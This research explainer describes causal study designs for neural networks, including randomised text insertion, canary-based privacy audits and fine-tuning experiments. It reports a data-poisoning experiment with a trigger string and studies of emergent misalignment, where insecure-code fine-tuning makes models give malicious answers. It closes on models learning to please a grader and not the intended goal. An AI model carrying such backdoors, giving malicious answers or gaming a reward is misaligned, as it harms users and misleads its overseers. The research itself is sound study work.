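# Study designs for causal claims about neural networks when randomised trials are impractical

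## What makes a claim about a neural network causal, and why can it often not be tested by a randomised trial?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During a training run, a program feeds the network batches of data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run. To turn an input into an output, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input is a text (the prompt) and the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

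Researchers want to know what causes a network to behave as it does. A certain book in the training data may have taught a model to recite a passage, a change to the training recipe may have improved its arithmetic, or one part of the network may make it refuse dangerous requests. Medical researchers test such claims with randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a drug. The equivalent for the book would be to train many networks and include it in the training data of a randomly chosen half. This costs too much for a large model and is impossible for a model that has already been trained. Researchers have therefore borrowed designs from economics, epidemiology and political science, where trials are also often impractical, and added some that work only because a network is easy to copy and examine inside.

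### Potential outcomes

A causal claim compares two conditions. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the notation for this comparison and credited it to the statistician Donald Rubin. Each unit, such as a patient, a text or a training run, has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the value the outcome would take with the treatment whose effect is in question, and Y(0), the value it would take without it. The causal effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). This effect always depends on the alternative to the treatment. For example, the effect of including a book in the training data can differ depending on whether the alternative is to leave it out or replace it with another book.

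We can observe only one of the two potential outcomes, because a model either trained on the book or did not. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and described two ways around it. The "scientific solution" is to assume that the unit stays the same between two measurements. For example, someone who flicks a switch and sees a lamp light up can reasonably conclude that the switch caused it, unless the lamp had been flickering by itself. The "statistical solution" is to treat some units, leave others untreated, and estimate the average effect instead of the effect on a single unit.

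A trained network is much like the room with the light switch, because a researcher can run it on a prompt, change an activation and run it again on the same prompt with the same weights. A training run is closer to another of Holland's examples, a pupil who spends a year in either a new arithmetic course or the old one. In principle, a developer could repeat the run from the same starting point with one book left out of the training data, but hardly anyone can afford to do that at the scale of current models.

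### From a question to a number

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) divides causal work into three steps. The first is to define the estimand, the quantity to be measured. In this paper, it is the average effect of training on a batch of texts on the model's ability to predict those same texts. Measuring that effect requires knowing how well the model would have predicted the texts without training on them, which cannot be observed. The second step, identification, is to state assumptions under which observable data can stand in for the missing quantity. If developers chose at random which texts to train on and which to hold back, the model's performance on the held-back texts can serve this purpose. The third step is to choose an estimator, the procedure that calculates an estimate from a finite sample. Here it subtracts the model's average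 performance on the held-back texts from its average performance on the training texts. More data makes the estimate more precise but does not correct for a false identification assumption.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, a developer has eight texts, four famous and four obscure, and trains a model on four of the eight. The outcome for each text is the percentage of questions about it that the model answers correctly.

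| Kind of text | Number in training | Number left out | Score with training, Y(1) | Score without training, Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 3 | 1 | 80 | 70 |
| Obscure | 1 | 3 | 50 | 20 |

An outsider who has only the results sees that the texts used in training score 72.5 on average and the rest 32.5, a gap of 40 points. But training adds only 10 points for a famous text and 30 for an obscure one. Fame is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome. It made the developer more likely to pick a text, and it also raises the score because many other pages in the training data discuss famous books. Even if none of the eight texts had been used in training, the developer's four picks would have scored 25 points higher on average than the other four.

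The average effect over all eight texts is 20 points. Over the four that the model trained on, it is 15 points, because three of those were famous and left little room for improvement. Statisticians call this second number the average effect on the treated. It measures the effect of the developer's actual choice, while the 20-point average measures the effect of training on all eight texts rather than none. Lesci and colleagues point out that the two are equal on average when the texts are chosen at random.

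An outsider who knows which texts are famous can recover both numbers by making the comparison within each row and then weighting the rows. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) works through a case with the same structure and points out that the data cannot be used to test the assumption that the known confounder is the only one. If the developer had tossed a coin for each text, the outsider would not need that assumption.

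Assigning texts by coin toss does not prevent interference, in which treating one unit changes the outcome of another. Suppose that one of the omitted obscure texts paraphrases the obscure text in training, which raises the model's score on the paraphrase from 20 to 40. The gap between the groups shrinks from 40 points to 35, although nothing has changed for the texts in training. Worse, the paraphrase no longer has a single Y(0), since its score without training now depends on which other texts the model saw. Lin and Liu (2026) explain in *Position* that the standard framework rules out interference through the stable unit treatment value assumption. This assumption is demanding when training data are full of quotations, translations and near-copies.

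### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual) by the information needed to answer them. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to a model that refuses harmful requests.

An associational question is whether the activations at some layer of the network predict refusal. Even if they do, the layer may have no part in producing the refusal, because of confounding inside the model, where something earlier in the network could drive both the activations and the refusal. To test for an effect, a researcher can intervene by replacing the activations with other values and measuring whether the rate of refusal changes. A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a harmful prompt that a user had tricked it into complying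 with.

Researchers cannot answer a question at a higher level using only information from a lower one. Recorded conversations alone, however many there are, do not show what an intervention would do. A successful drug trial does not show that a given patient would have stayed ill without the drug because, as Pearl notes, nobody can go back and leave the same patient untreated. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) connects the levels to *potential outcomes* by classifying causal quantities according to whether they concern potential outcomes one at a time, jointly, or for an individual unit.

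A patient can't be observed both with and without a treatment at the same time, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with an activation changed. Joshi and colleagues are still doubtful about most counterfactual claims in this field. Such a claim has a definite meaning only once someone has specified what stays fixed while the activation changes, and there is more than one option in a network whose parts all feed into one another.

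### Four kinds of claim

One kind of causal claim is that a piece of data changed a particular model, for instance that a released chatbot can recite the opening chapter of a novel because the novel was in its training set. Only one such model exists, and its training is over. Its developer may also keep the weights and data private, so that outsiders see only the model's answers to prompts. Even a generous budget for new training runs would not quite settle the claim, because new runs produce different models.

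New training runs can measure the effect of data, or of a training method, on an architecture, which is the average effect over many runs of the same kind of network with different starting weights and data orders. Lesci and colleagues sharply distinguish this average from the effect on one model, and criticise earlier work on memorisation for measuring the effect on the architecture when it was meant to study the model. A court hearing a copyright case would care about the effect on the single model, while a developer choosing how to train the next model would care about the average.

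A randomised trial can measure an average effect, but the training runs it needs are often too expensive. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a single run for every experiment, citing the cost. To estimate the noise, the paper repeats the last tenth of one run on three different sets of data, and the average score has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. That check leaves out variation from the starting weights and the first nine tenths of training.

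One training run per condition is a sample of one and can be badly misleading. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, re-examined a method that briefly trains a model on artificial strings of brackets before training it on natural language. Earlier work had reported, from one run of a model with a billion weights, that the method saves a third of the training data. They tested 48 set-ups with their smallest models, varying the natural language, the artificial language and the way text was split into tokens. They ran each set-up three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. The method helped in all three runs in 20 set-ups and hurt in all three in 6. In the remaining 22, it helped in some runs and hurt in others, so a single run could have shown either result.

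How much the seed matters depends on the outcome. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Average accuracy was much the same across seeds, apart from two runs that had visibly gone wrong. Individual answers varied more. Two models that differed only in their seed scored about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A single run may therefore be good evidence of a recipe's average score but weak evidence of why a model gives a certain answer. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a similar difference between outcomes within one experiment, where the gain in average task performance stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points across three seeds while the effect on a test of grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

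*Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that larger models, with 1.3 billion weights, also differed greatly in benchmark accuracy between seeds, even with the order of the data held fixed. The *PolyPythias* runs stop at 410 million weights because larger runs would take too much computing, so the best evidence on seeds comes from models far smaller than the ones people use.

Claims about components raise a different difficulty. Here the treatment is a change to some internal part and the outcome is the network's output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the network's own chain of computations as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The effect of a component z on an input x is then

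m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where m is some measure of the output, z₁ is the value that the component takes by itself, and "do" marks that the researcher has forced it to the value z₂. Anyone with access to the weights can compute this for as many prompts as they like. Random assignment would add little, since every prompt can serve as its own control.

A clean intervention is hard to define. The component may be a single neuron, a whole layer or a direction that spans many neurons. The forced value may be zero, an average over many inputs, or a value copied from a run on another prompt, and each choice defines a different effect. If the component is never zero in normal operation, setting it to zero produces an output that partly reflects how unusual that state is. A replacement may also activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive, a possibility that Lin and Liu list among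 the usually unstated assumptions of such work.

The most ambitious claim is that a network implements a certain algorithm, such as adding two numbers by carrying digits. Mueller and colleagues treat such an algorithm as a complete causal graph that explains how the model will behave on new inputs. One measured effect cannot establish a whole graph. Joshi and colleagues argue that if replacing a set of components changes the output, the experiment has shown that changing this set is enough to shift the behaviour, but not that the behaviour needs the set or that no other set would do as well. Randomising the interventions would not help to choose between two algorithms that predict the same result for every intervention tried. Joshi and colleagues judged that about half of 186 claims in 50 papers could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed, and Lin and Liu found no dedicated section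 on identification assumptions in any paper they audited.

### Who assigns the treatment

Studies also differ in who decides which units receive the treatment, and how. In a randomised experiment, the researcher leaves the decision to chance. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, adds that haphazard assignment is not enough. If a researcher blew a fan at a pile of applications sorted by surname and treated the ones that landed on the floor, names from the top of the pile would be over-represented, along with any characteristics associated with those names. A trial avoids this bias by using a device, such as a shuffled deck of cards or a random number generator, that assigns treatment with known probabilities and without regard to the potential outcomes.

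In a non-random intervention, the researcher controls the treatment but does not assign it at random, as when setting a chosen component to zero. Titiunik observes that such experiments are common throughout the natural sciences, where prior knowledge makes a controlled environment possible. They rest on the same reasoning as the inference that flipping a switch turned on a light, which assumes that nothing else changed.

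In a quasi-experiment, the researcher does not randomise the treatment, but the way it came about still supports a causal comparison. For example, a developer might keep only the web pages that score above a quality threshold, and pages just above and just below it would be nearly alike. A natural experiment relies on an event outside the researcher's design. *Conceptualising Natural and Quasi Experiments in Public Health* (de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2020) describes the textbook case, cholera in Victorian London. Two companies supplied water to houses in the same area, in an essentially random pattern, and one of them had moved its intake to a cleaner source. Its customers died of cholera much less often. A software fault that drops part of the data from a training run could similarly provide a natural experiment on a neural network.

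de Vocht and colleagues describe several competing ways to distinguish natural experiments from quasi-experiments, and some writers also count researcher-led interventions without randomisation as quasi-experiments. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) summarise the current British guidance for health research in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*. The guidance defines natural experiments broadly, to include any event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population by exposure. It does not require the division to be "as-if randomised", a phrase it describes as hard to define.

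Titiunik has a more basic objection to the phrase "natural experiment". In a trial the researcher knows the probability of every possible assignment, but in a natural experiment nobody does, so the resemblance to a trial can make a study seem more credible than it is. For neural networks, records sometimes show how the assignment was made. If a developer shuffled the training data with published code and a published seed, an outsider can reconstruct the exact random order of the texts, and the case is what Titiunik calls a randomised third-party experiment. If an undisclosed filter or a software fault sorted the data, the outsider has to argue that the sorting was unrelated to the outcome.

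## How much can still be randomised inside a single training run?

A developer who can afford only one training run cannot compare treated runs with untreated ones. But a single run uses millions of texts, and the developer can choose at random which of them to include. The unit of randomisation is then the text, or a fact or a string of marker characters, rather than the run. The excluded texts are the control group, and the developer compares them with the included texts within one model.

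Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* while training a model with 1.3 billion weights. They inserted made-up passages into books at random, then tested whether the finished model's predictions revealed which passages it had trained on. For long passages repeated many times, the test reached an AUC of 0.75. This means it would pick an inserted passage over one left out 75% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

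Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built *Hubble*, a suite of open models with 1 or 8 billion weights, this way. They took book passages, biographies, chat logs and questions from benchmarks (standard tests for language models), and randomly assigned each item to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data. They also deleted 7,540 documents that overlapped with these items, so that items assigned zero copies would not appear in the training data. The inserted text totalled about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller of their two training sets.

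Random assignment separates the effect of repetition from the effects of confounders such as how simple a text is. In the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens, a test based on prediction error barely distinguished passages inserted once from those left out (AUC 0.54). AUC rose to 0.73 for passages inserted 16 times and 0.996 for those inserted 64 times. Wei and colleagues also compared popular books with unpopular ones, expecting the model to memorise the popular ones better. They found no noticeable difference in the smaller model and only a slight one in the larger. This comparison is observational because researchers can't assign popularity at random.

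Interference occurred with questions from WinoGrande, a benchmark that includes pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers. Models trained on some of the questions did worse on the left-out questions than standard models trained without insertions, and they did especially badly on left-out questions that were paired with inserted ones. If, hypothetically, training raised accuracy on the inserted questions from 60% to 90% and lowered it on the others from 60% to 55%, the comparison inside the run would give an effect of 35 points, although the inserted questions gained only 30. Wei and colleagues could detect the damage to the control group because they had also trained the standard models.

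### Ten experiments in one run

A single training run can hold several unrelated studies as well as thousands of randomised texts. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) put ten experiments into one training run of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. The run used 210 billion tokens, and the experiments altered 3.7 billion of them, or 1.8%.

| Experiment | Change to the training data | Tokens altered | Result |
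|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark contamination* | Test questions with answers, repeated 4 to 144 times | 106 million | Accuracy gain of about 1 point after 4 copies, 19 points after 144 |
| Memorisation patterns* | Conversations with marker tokens at the end | 246 million | Rare tokens were the easiest markers to detect |
| Verbatim memorisation* | Removal of 1,000 sequences that the original model could recite | 1.1 billion | The new model still completed 74% of them |
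| Poisoning* | Examples that pair a trigger string with unwanted behaviour | 235 million | The trigger made the model repeat its prompt or produce gibberish |
| Forgetting curves* | Nine whole batches swapped for fresh ones | 19 million | Predictions on a batch improved just after training on it, then lost most of the gain |
| Knowledge acquisition | Texts about invented entities, in numbers adjusted during training | 26 million | The model answered 25% of questions about them |
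| Mathematical reasoning | 500,000 synthetic school problems | 180 million | Large gains on easy problems |
| Watermarks | Random noise added to the numbers that represent some texts | 210 million | The noise remained detectable |
| News articles | Articles repeated up to 100 times | 152 million | None reported |
| Random replacements | Ordinary text swapped for other ordinary text | 1.5 billion | None reported |

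*Replication of an earlier result.

The baseline was the original OLMo-2-1B at the same point in its training. Both models had the same architecture and starting weights, and they trained on the same batches in the same order, apart from the alterations. Bordt and Pawelczyk also gave both the same final phase of training, in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls to zero. The run took 15 days on one machine with eight graphics processors, so ten separate runs would have occupied that machine for five months.

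The alterations hardly changed general performance. On 10,000 held-out benchmark questions, the baseline scored 55.51% and the altered model 55.15%. With only one training run per model, the 0.36-point gap could easily be noise.

Some of the ten experiments are randomised comparisons inside the run. For the experiment on memorisation patterns, Bordt and Pawelczyk randomly divided conversations into 29 conditions of 4,000 each, with almost 35,000 more held out. The mathematics experiment has no such control group, because training on some problems helps with all similar ones, so its evidence comes from comparing the baseline model with the altered one. Accuracy on one-step problems was 39.2% in the baseline and 99.6% in the altered model, a difference far too large to attribute to chance or to the other nine experiments. On twelve-step problems, which were longer than any in the training data,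 accuracy was 2.6% in the baseline and 6.4% in the altered model. Bordt and Pawelczyk describe this improvement as statistically significant, but their calculation accounts only for variation between test problems, not between training runs.

All five replications succeeded, which suggests that the experiments did not seriously disturb one another. This is fairly weak evidence, because the aim was to reproduce the pattern of each earlier finding and not its size. In the verbatim memorisation experiment, for instance, the model completed 74% of the removed sequences, compared with about 40% in the earlier study. The difference may come from the newer model or from the other experiments in the run, and it is not possible to tell which from the replication.

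### Testing whether experiments disturb one another

Bordt and Pawelczyk state exactly what has to be true for a shared run to work. Write Yᵢ(S) for the outcome of experiment i when the run contains the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

for every experiment i and every set T of other experiments. In words, it makes no difference to an experiment's outcome which others share the run. This is the no-interference assumption from the previous section, applied to experiments instead of texts. If it holds, the difference between a run with all ten experiments and a run with none gives the effect of each experiment on its own outcome.

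Checking the condition directly would take a separate run for every combination, which is the expense that the method is meant to avoid. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore use a cheaper test before the main run:

1. Take a checkpoint of the baseline model, in this case after 210 billion tokens.
2. Train it for another 100 steps with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the tokens, then measure the outcomes of all the experiments.
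3. Go back to the checkpoint and do the same for each of the other experiments, and once more with the data from all of them together.
4. Put the changes in a grid, with a row for each set of training data and a column for each outcome. Large values off the diagonal mean that one experiment's data affected another experiment's outcome.

They also trained the model for 2,000 steps without any insertions, scoring it every 100 steps, to find out how much the scores vary on their own.

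They first tried the test on ten benchmarks they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on its harder companion ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Many other pairs of benchmarks also affected each other, so the test can detect dependence. When they applied it to their own experiments, every value off the diagonal was small and statistically insignificant. The results were similar with a later checkpoint, with models of 7 and 13 billion weights, and with a tenth of the dose.

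The test is much better at detecting fast effects than slow ones, because it lasts only 100 steps and the main run lasts 100,000. Although 1% is a high concentration, it amounts to only about 2 million tokens over 100 steps, while even the smallest of the ten experiments altered 19 million. If the mathematics problems gradually changed how the model represents numbers, and this later changed how it memorised dates, 100 steps would probably be too few to detect the effect.

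The grid's off-diagonal values also don't match the independence condition. They measure what experiment j does to the outcome of experiment i when i is absent, but the condition is about runs in which i is present. For example, the poisoning data might do nothing to a model that has never learned the invented facts, yet speed up forgetting in a model that has. The off-diagonal value would then be zero. Only the row with all the data together could reveal this interaction, and even there, two disturbances in opposite directions could cancel out. Bordt and Pawelczyk acknowledge that interactions can be more complex than the common forms they test for.

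The verbatim memorisation experiment, which accounts for more than a quarter of the altered tokens, could not be tested. Its treatment is leaving certain passages out of the whole training run, and leaving them out for 100 steps has no effect on a model that has already trained on them many times.

The test is therefore useful for ruling out combinations that obviously clash, but passing it does not establish independence over a full run. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise care when two experiments target similar behaviour. Wei and colleagues ran a more demanding check on Hubble by training three more models from scratch, each with insertions from only one of their three areas (copyright, privacy and benchmark contamination). The results matched those of the model with all three. This check tests for slow interactions between areas, but not for interactions between texts in the same area, such as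 the WinoGrande twins.

### Privacy audits by coin flip

Privacy researchers also use random insertion, to check a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. A training algorithm has this property, with parameter ε, if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. (The full definition also allows a small probability of failure, ignored here.) A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Developers prove an upper limit on ε, but the proof or the code can contain mistakes, so an audit looks for evidence that the true ε is higher than claimed. The traditional method is to train hundreds of models with and without one example, which is infeasible for a large model.

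Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to do it with a single model. The auditor prepares many marker examples, known as canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor scores every canary, for example by how well the model predicts it. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and may decline to guess about the rest. If the guarantee holds, each guess is right with a probability of at most

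e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

At ε = 0 this is 50%, the same as guessing blindly.

Suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses and 75 are right. A success rate of 75% corresponds to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Some of those guesses may have been lucky, so the auditor looks for the lowest success rate that could plausibly have produced the result. If each guess had a 67% chance of being right, 75 or more would be correct in about one audit in twenty. The auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the true ε is at least the value corresponding to 67%, which is about 0.7. A developer who had claimed ε = 0.5 would have to look for a mistake. Using more canaries gives a tighter bound, and 750 correct guesses out of 1,000 would raise it to nearly 1.

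Steinke and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with 5,000 canaries, giving the auditor access to every step of training. For models with proven limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The canaries reduced accuracy only slightly, from 78% to 76% in the model with the loosest limit. The bounds are looser than those from audits with many runs, and much looser still when the auditor sees only the finished model.

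Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, identify interference as the main obstacle to tighter bounds. Their example is an algorithm that takes a list of ones and zeros and reports only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Anyone who knows all but one of the entries can work out the last, so the algorithm offers no privacy. But when a one-run audit randomises every entry, the auditor knows none of them and can guess each one no better than chance. A one-run audit also misses leaks that affect only a few examples or happen only in rare runs.

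Interference does less harm in an audit than in a study like Hubble, where it biases the estimated effect, possibly upwards. It makes an audit's lower bound too low, but the bound remains valid, because the proof by Steinke and colleagues holds even when canaries affect one another's scores. A high bound is therefore good evidence of a leak, but a low one does little to establish privacy.

Researchers have recently tried to recover some of the lost precision. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) explain that similar canaries interfere most, because including one makes the model less sensitive to the other. Their method selects and adjusts canaries so that each strongly affects its own score but barely affects the others' scores, and it gave higher privacy-leakage estimates on small image models. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) instead improves the statistics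 by using the canaries' full scores, which earlier methods reduced to yes-or-no guesses.

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) gave a language model with 12 billion weights further training on a collection of company emails, with 3,000 canaries inserted and another 3,000 held out. They scored each canary by how much the model's prediction of it improved during this training, which corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. They recommend inserting canaries in the run that produces the final model, so that the audit applies to the model people will use.

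### Treatments that reach the whole run

Random insertion works when a developer can apply the treatment to some texts and not others. This rules out the learning rate, the architecture, the number of weights and the total amount of training data, which are the same for every text in the run. A large shift in the data mix, such as doubling the share of computer code, also applies to the whole run. Even if a developer chose the extra code at random, the shift could change how the model handles every other text, leaving no unaffected texts for comparison.

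*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) combines a treatment that varies within a training run with one that applies to the whole run. The study divides book excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810, balanced by how well another model could already predict them, and varies the number of exposures from 1 to 128. One model is enough to measure the effect of repetition. But the main question is whether memorisation changes when a model learns to fill in missing middles of texts instead of always reading from left to right. Each run has to use one format or the other, so the study needed pairs of models trained on the same data in the two formats.

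Wei and colleagues needed separate runs for the same reason when they studied the size of the training set in Hubble. They found that a text repeated the same number of times was memorised less strongly among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. They also used six separate runs to study timing, and found that the final model had not memorised texts inserted only in the first quarter of training. A developer can also study timing within a single run by randomly assigning some texts to an early stage and others to a late one. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted one group of test questions early in their shared run and watched the effect fade.

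What a single run can show depends on the outcome as much as on the treatment. A researcher can measure a model's memory of each passage separately, so one run supplies thousands of outcomes. Overall accuracy and the general tendency to refuse requests each provide only one outcome per run, so a researcher who wants to know how a few inserted texts changed either of them needs at least one other model for comparison.

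Even with thousands of inserted texts, one run measures the effect on one model, not the average effect for its architecture. The results may not carry over to other model sizes either, since Bordt and Pawelczyk found that most effects were weaker in smaller models. The researcher also has to arrange the insertions before training starts. Once a model is finished, the closest substitute is variation in its data order that nobody designed as an experiment.

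## What can be learned from smaller or altered copies of a model?

Comparing two mixtures of training data takes at least two training runs. When full-size runs cost too much, researchers may train small models on both mixtures and assume that the mixture that works better for them will also work better for a large model. Or they may copy an existing model, give the copy a short period of extra training, known as fine-tuning, and measure what changes. Either experiment can be sound, with a proper control group and a clear outcome, but its result may not hold for the model of interest.

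### From small models to large ones

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small models lead to the right choice of training data. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, using three random seeds, and scored them on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion weights. With models of 150 million weights, which need roughly a fiftieth of the computation, this was true of about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

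Some errors in choosing a dataset from small training runs come from random variation, and more runs would reduce them. Others occur because one dataset is better for small models and another for large ones, which repeating the small runs cannot reveal. In principle, a curve fitted to results at several small sizes could predict such a reversal. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting one, and none led to better decisions for the same computation than ranking the datasets at a single size.

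The usefulness of small models also depends on which outcome is measured. Small models solve so few programming problems that their accuracy is almost useless for comparing datasets. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that small models gave to correct solutions, about 80% of the resulting predictions about large models' accuracy were right. The same change did not help with two mathematics benchmarks.

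At each size, these models all trained with the same settings, whatever the dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this is the wrong comparison, because a developer would adjust the settings to suit the chosen dataset. They compared a collection of web pages with a version filtered more strictly for repetition. In a model with 125 million weights, the original collection gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version was better at a slightly higher rate.

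A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. One training step with learning rate η changes the error on held-out text by roughly

−aη + ½bη².

Here a measures how well the step's direction matches the direction that would reduce the held-out error, and b measures how sharply the error curves along the step. Suppose dataset A has a = 10 and b = 80, while dataset B has a = 8 and b = 20. At η = 0.01, A reduces the error by 0.096 and B by 0.079. At η = 0.1, A reduces it by 0.6 and B by 0.7, so the order flips.

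Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, where the first term dominates. On 23 datasets, they compared the ranking from small models with the ranking from larger models whose settings they had tuned for each dataset. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones. Models trained this slowly perform poorly, so the method helps choose between datasets but does not estimate how much the better one would improve a large model. Neither study tested models with more than 1 billion weights, and the models that companies now release are far larger.

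An effect can also be absent in small models. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their joint run of ten experiments at three other model sizes, and the inserted mathematics problems improved reasoning only in models with at least 546 million weights. Someone who had tested only the smallest model, with 179 million, would have concluded that the problems were useless. Yet that model did learn from other insertions, since the poisoning attack worked on it and it could answer some questions about the invented entities. Other effects vary less with size. Lesci and colleagues, for example, found similar patterns of memorisation across model sizes.

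Small experiments allow a degree of control that is impossible with natural text. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on strings of symbols generated by simple random machines to test how performance on a pattern depends on how often it occurs in training. When they let the pattern's frequency vary naturally, other properties of the strings, such as their length, varied with it. When they set the frequency themselves, the results were different, and in one set of experiments the trend reversed. This is good evidence that correlations can mislead, but weak evidence about how many examples a chatbot needs to learn a programming language.

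### Variation between random seeds

In *DataDecide*, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some datasets, even at 1 billion weights. If each run has standard deviation σ and each condition has n runs, the difference between the two averages has standard deviation

σ√(2/n).

If the standard deviation between training runs (σ) is 2 points, the difference between two conditions with one run each has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Two equally good datasets would then differ by 3 points or more about 29% of the time, compared with about 7% with three runs per condition. Adding test questions measures each model more precisely but does not reduce the variation between runs. A researcher with only one run per condition cannot estimate σ at all.

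This calculation assumes that results follow a bell curve, but training runs occasionally go badly wrong. Both failed runs in *PolyPythias* were among the ten at the largest size, 410 million weights. Ten runs are too few to establish the true failure rate, but if it were one in five, a comparison of two single runs would have a 32% chance of containing exactly one failure, which could easily be mistaken for a large effect of the treatment. van der Wal and colleagues found warning signs, including sudden spikes in training error and unusual statistics of the weights, that appeared long before the benchmark scores fell.

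### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Copies of one finished model start from identical weights, so differences between pre-training runs cannot explain differences between the copies. The only remaining randomness comes from fine-tuning, which often takes little enough compute to repeat.

A well-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the size of the effect depended on the questions. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing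 the results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls in the original study. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational material did not produce it either, so the insecure code alone was not enough, and the context in which the model supplied it must have mattered.

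Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, then fine-tuned copies on one set or the other, with three seeds each. The incorrect answers caused broad misalignment and the correct ones did not. Because the questions were identical, the answers must have made the difference. The same happened with a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training.

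Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the comparison between insecure and secure code on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They had each model complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and used another model to score the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They measured the effect as the score after training on secure code minus the score after training on insecure code. Comparing with the original model would have exaggerated the effect, because training on secure code also lowered alignment somewhat. They ran each condition with two seeds, and five models showed a statistically significant gap with at least one seed.

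| Model | Weights (billions) | Gap with one seed | Gap with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

*Statistically significant.

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent only in the top two models, but the other three may have a real, smaller effect that is hard to measure well with two runs. The gaps in those three models were positive with both seeds, and a significant result with one seed and a non-significant result with the other does not prove that the seeds differ.

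Both models with a consistent effect have more than 200 billion weights, so an experiment on a small model could easily have missed it. However, 200 billion is not a firm threshold, since *Re-Emergent Misalignment* reports that one of the strongest effects in the original study was in a model with 32 billion weights.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on its length. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task after 8 of 40 steps but showed no significant misalignment. A claim about the effect of "training on insecure code" therefore needs to specify how much training the model received.

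### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Researchers can also use fine-tuning to find out what an earlier stage of training did to a model. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell which of these the model has learned by watching what it does.

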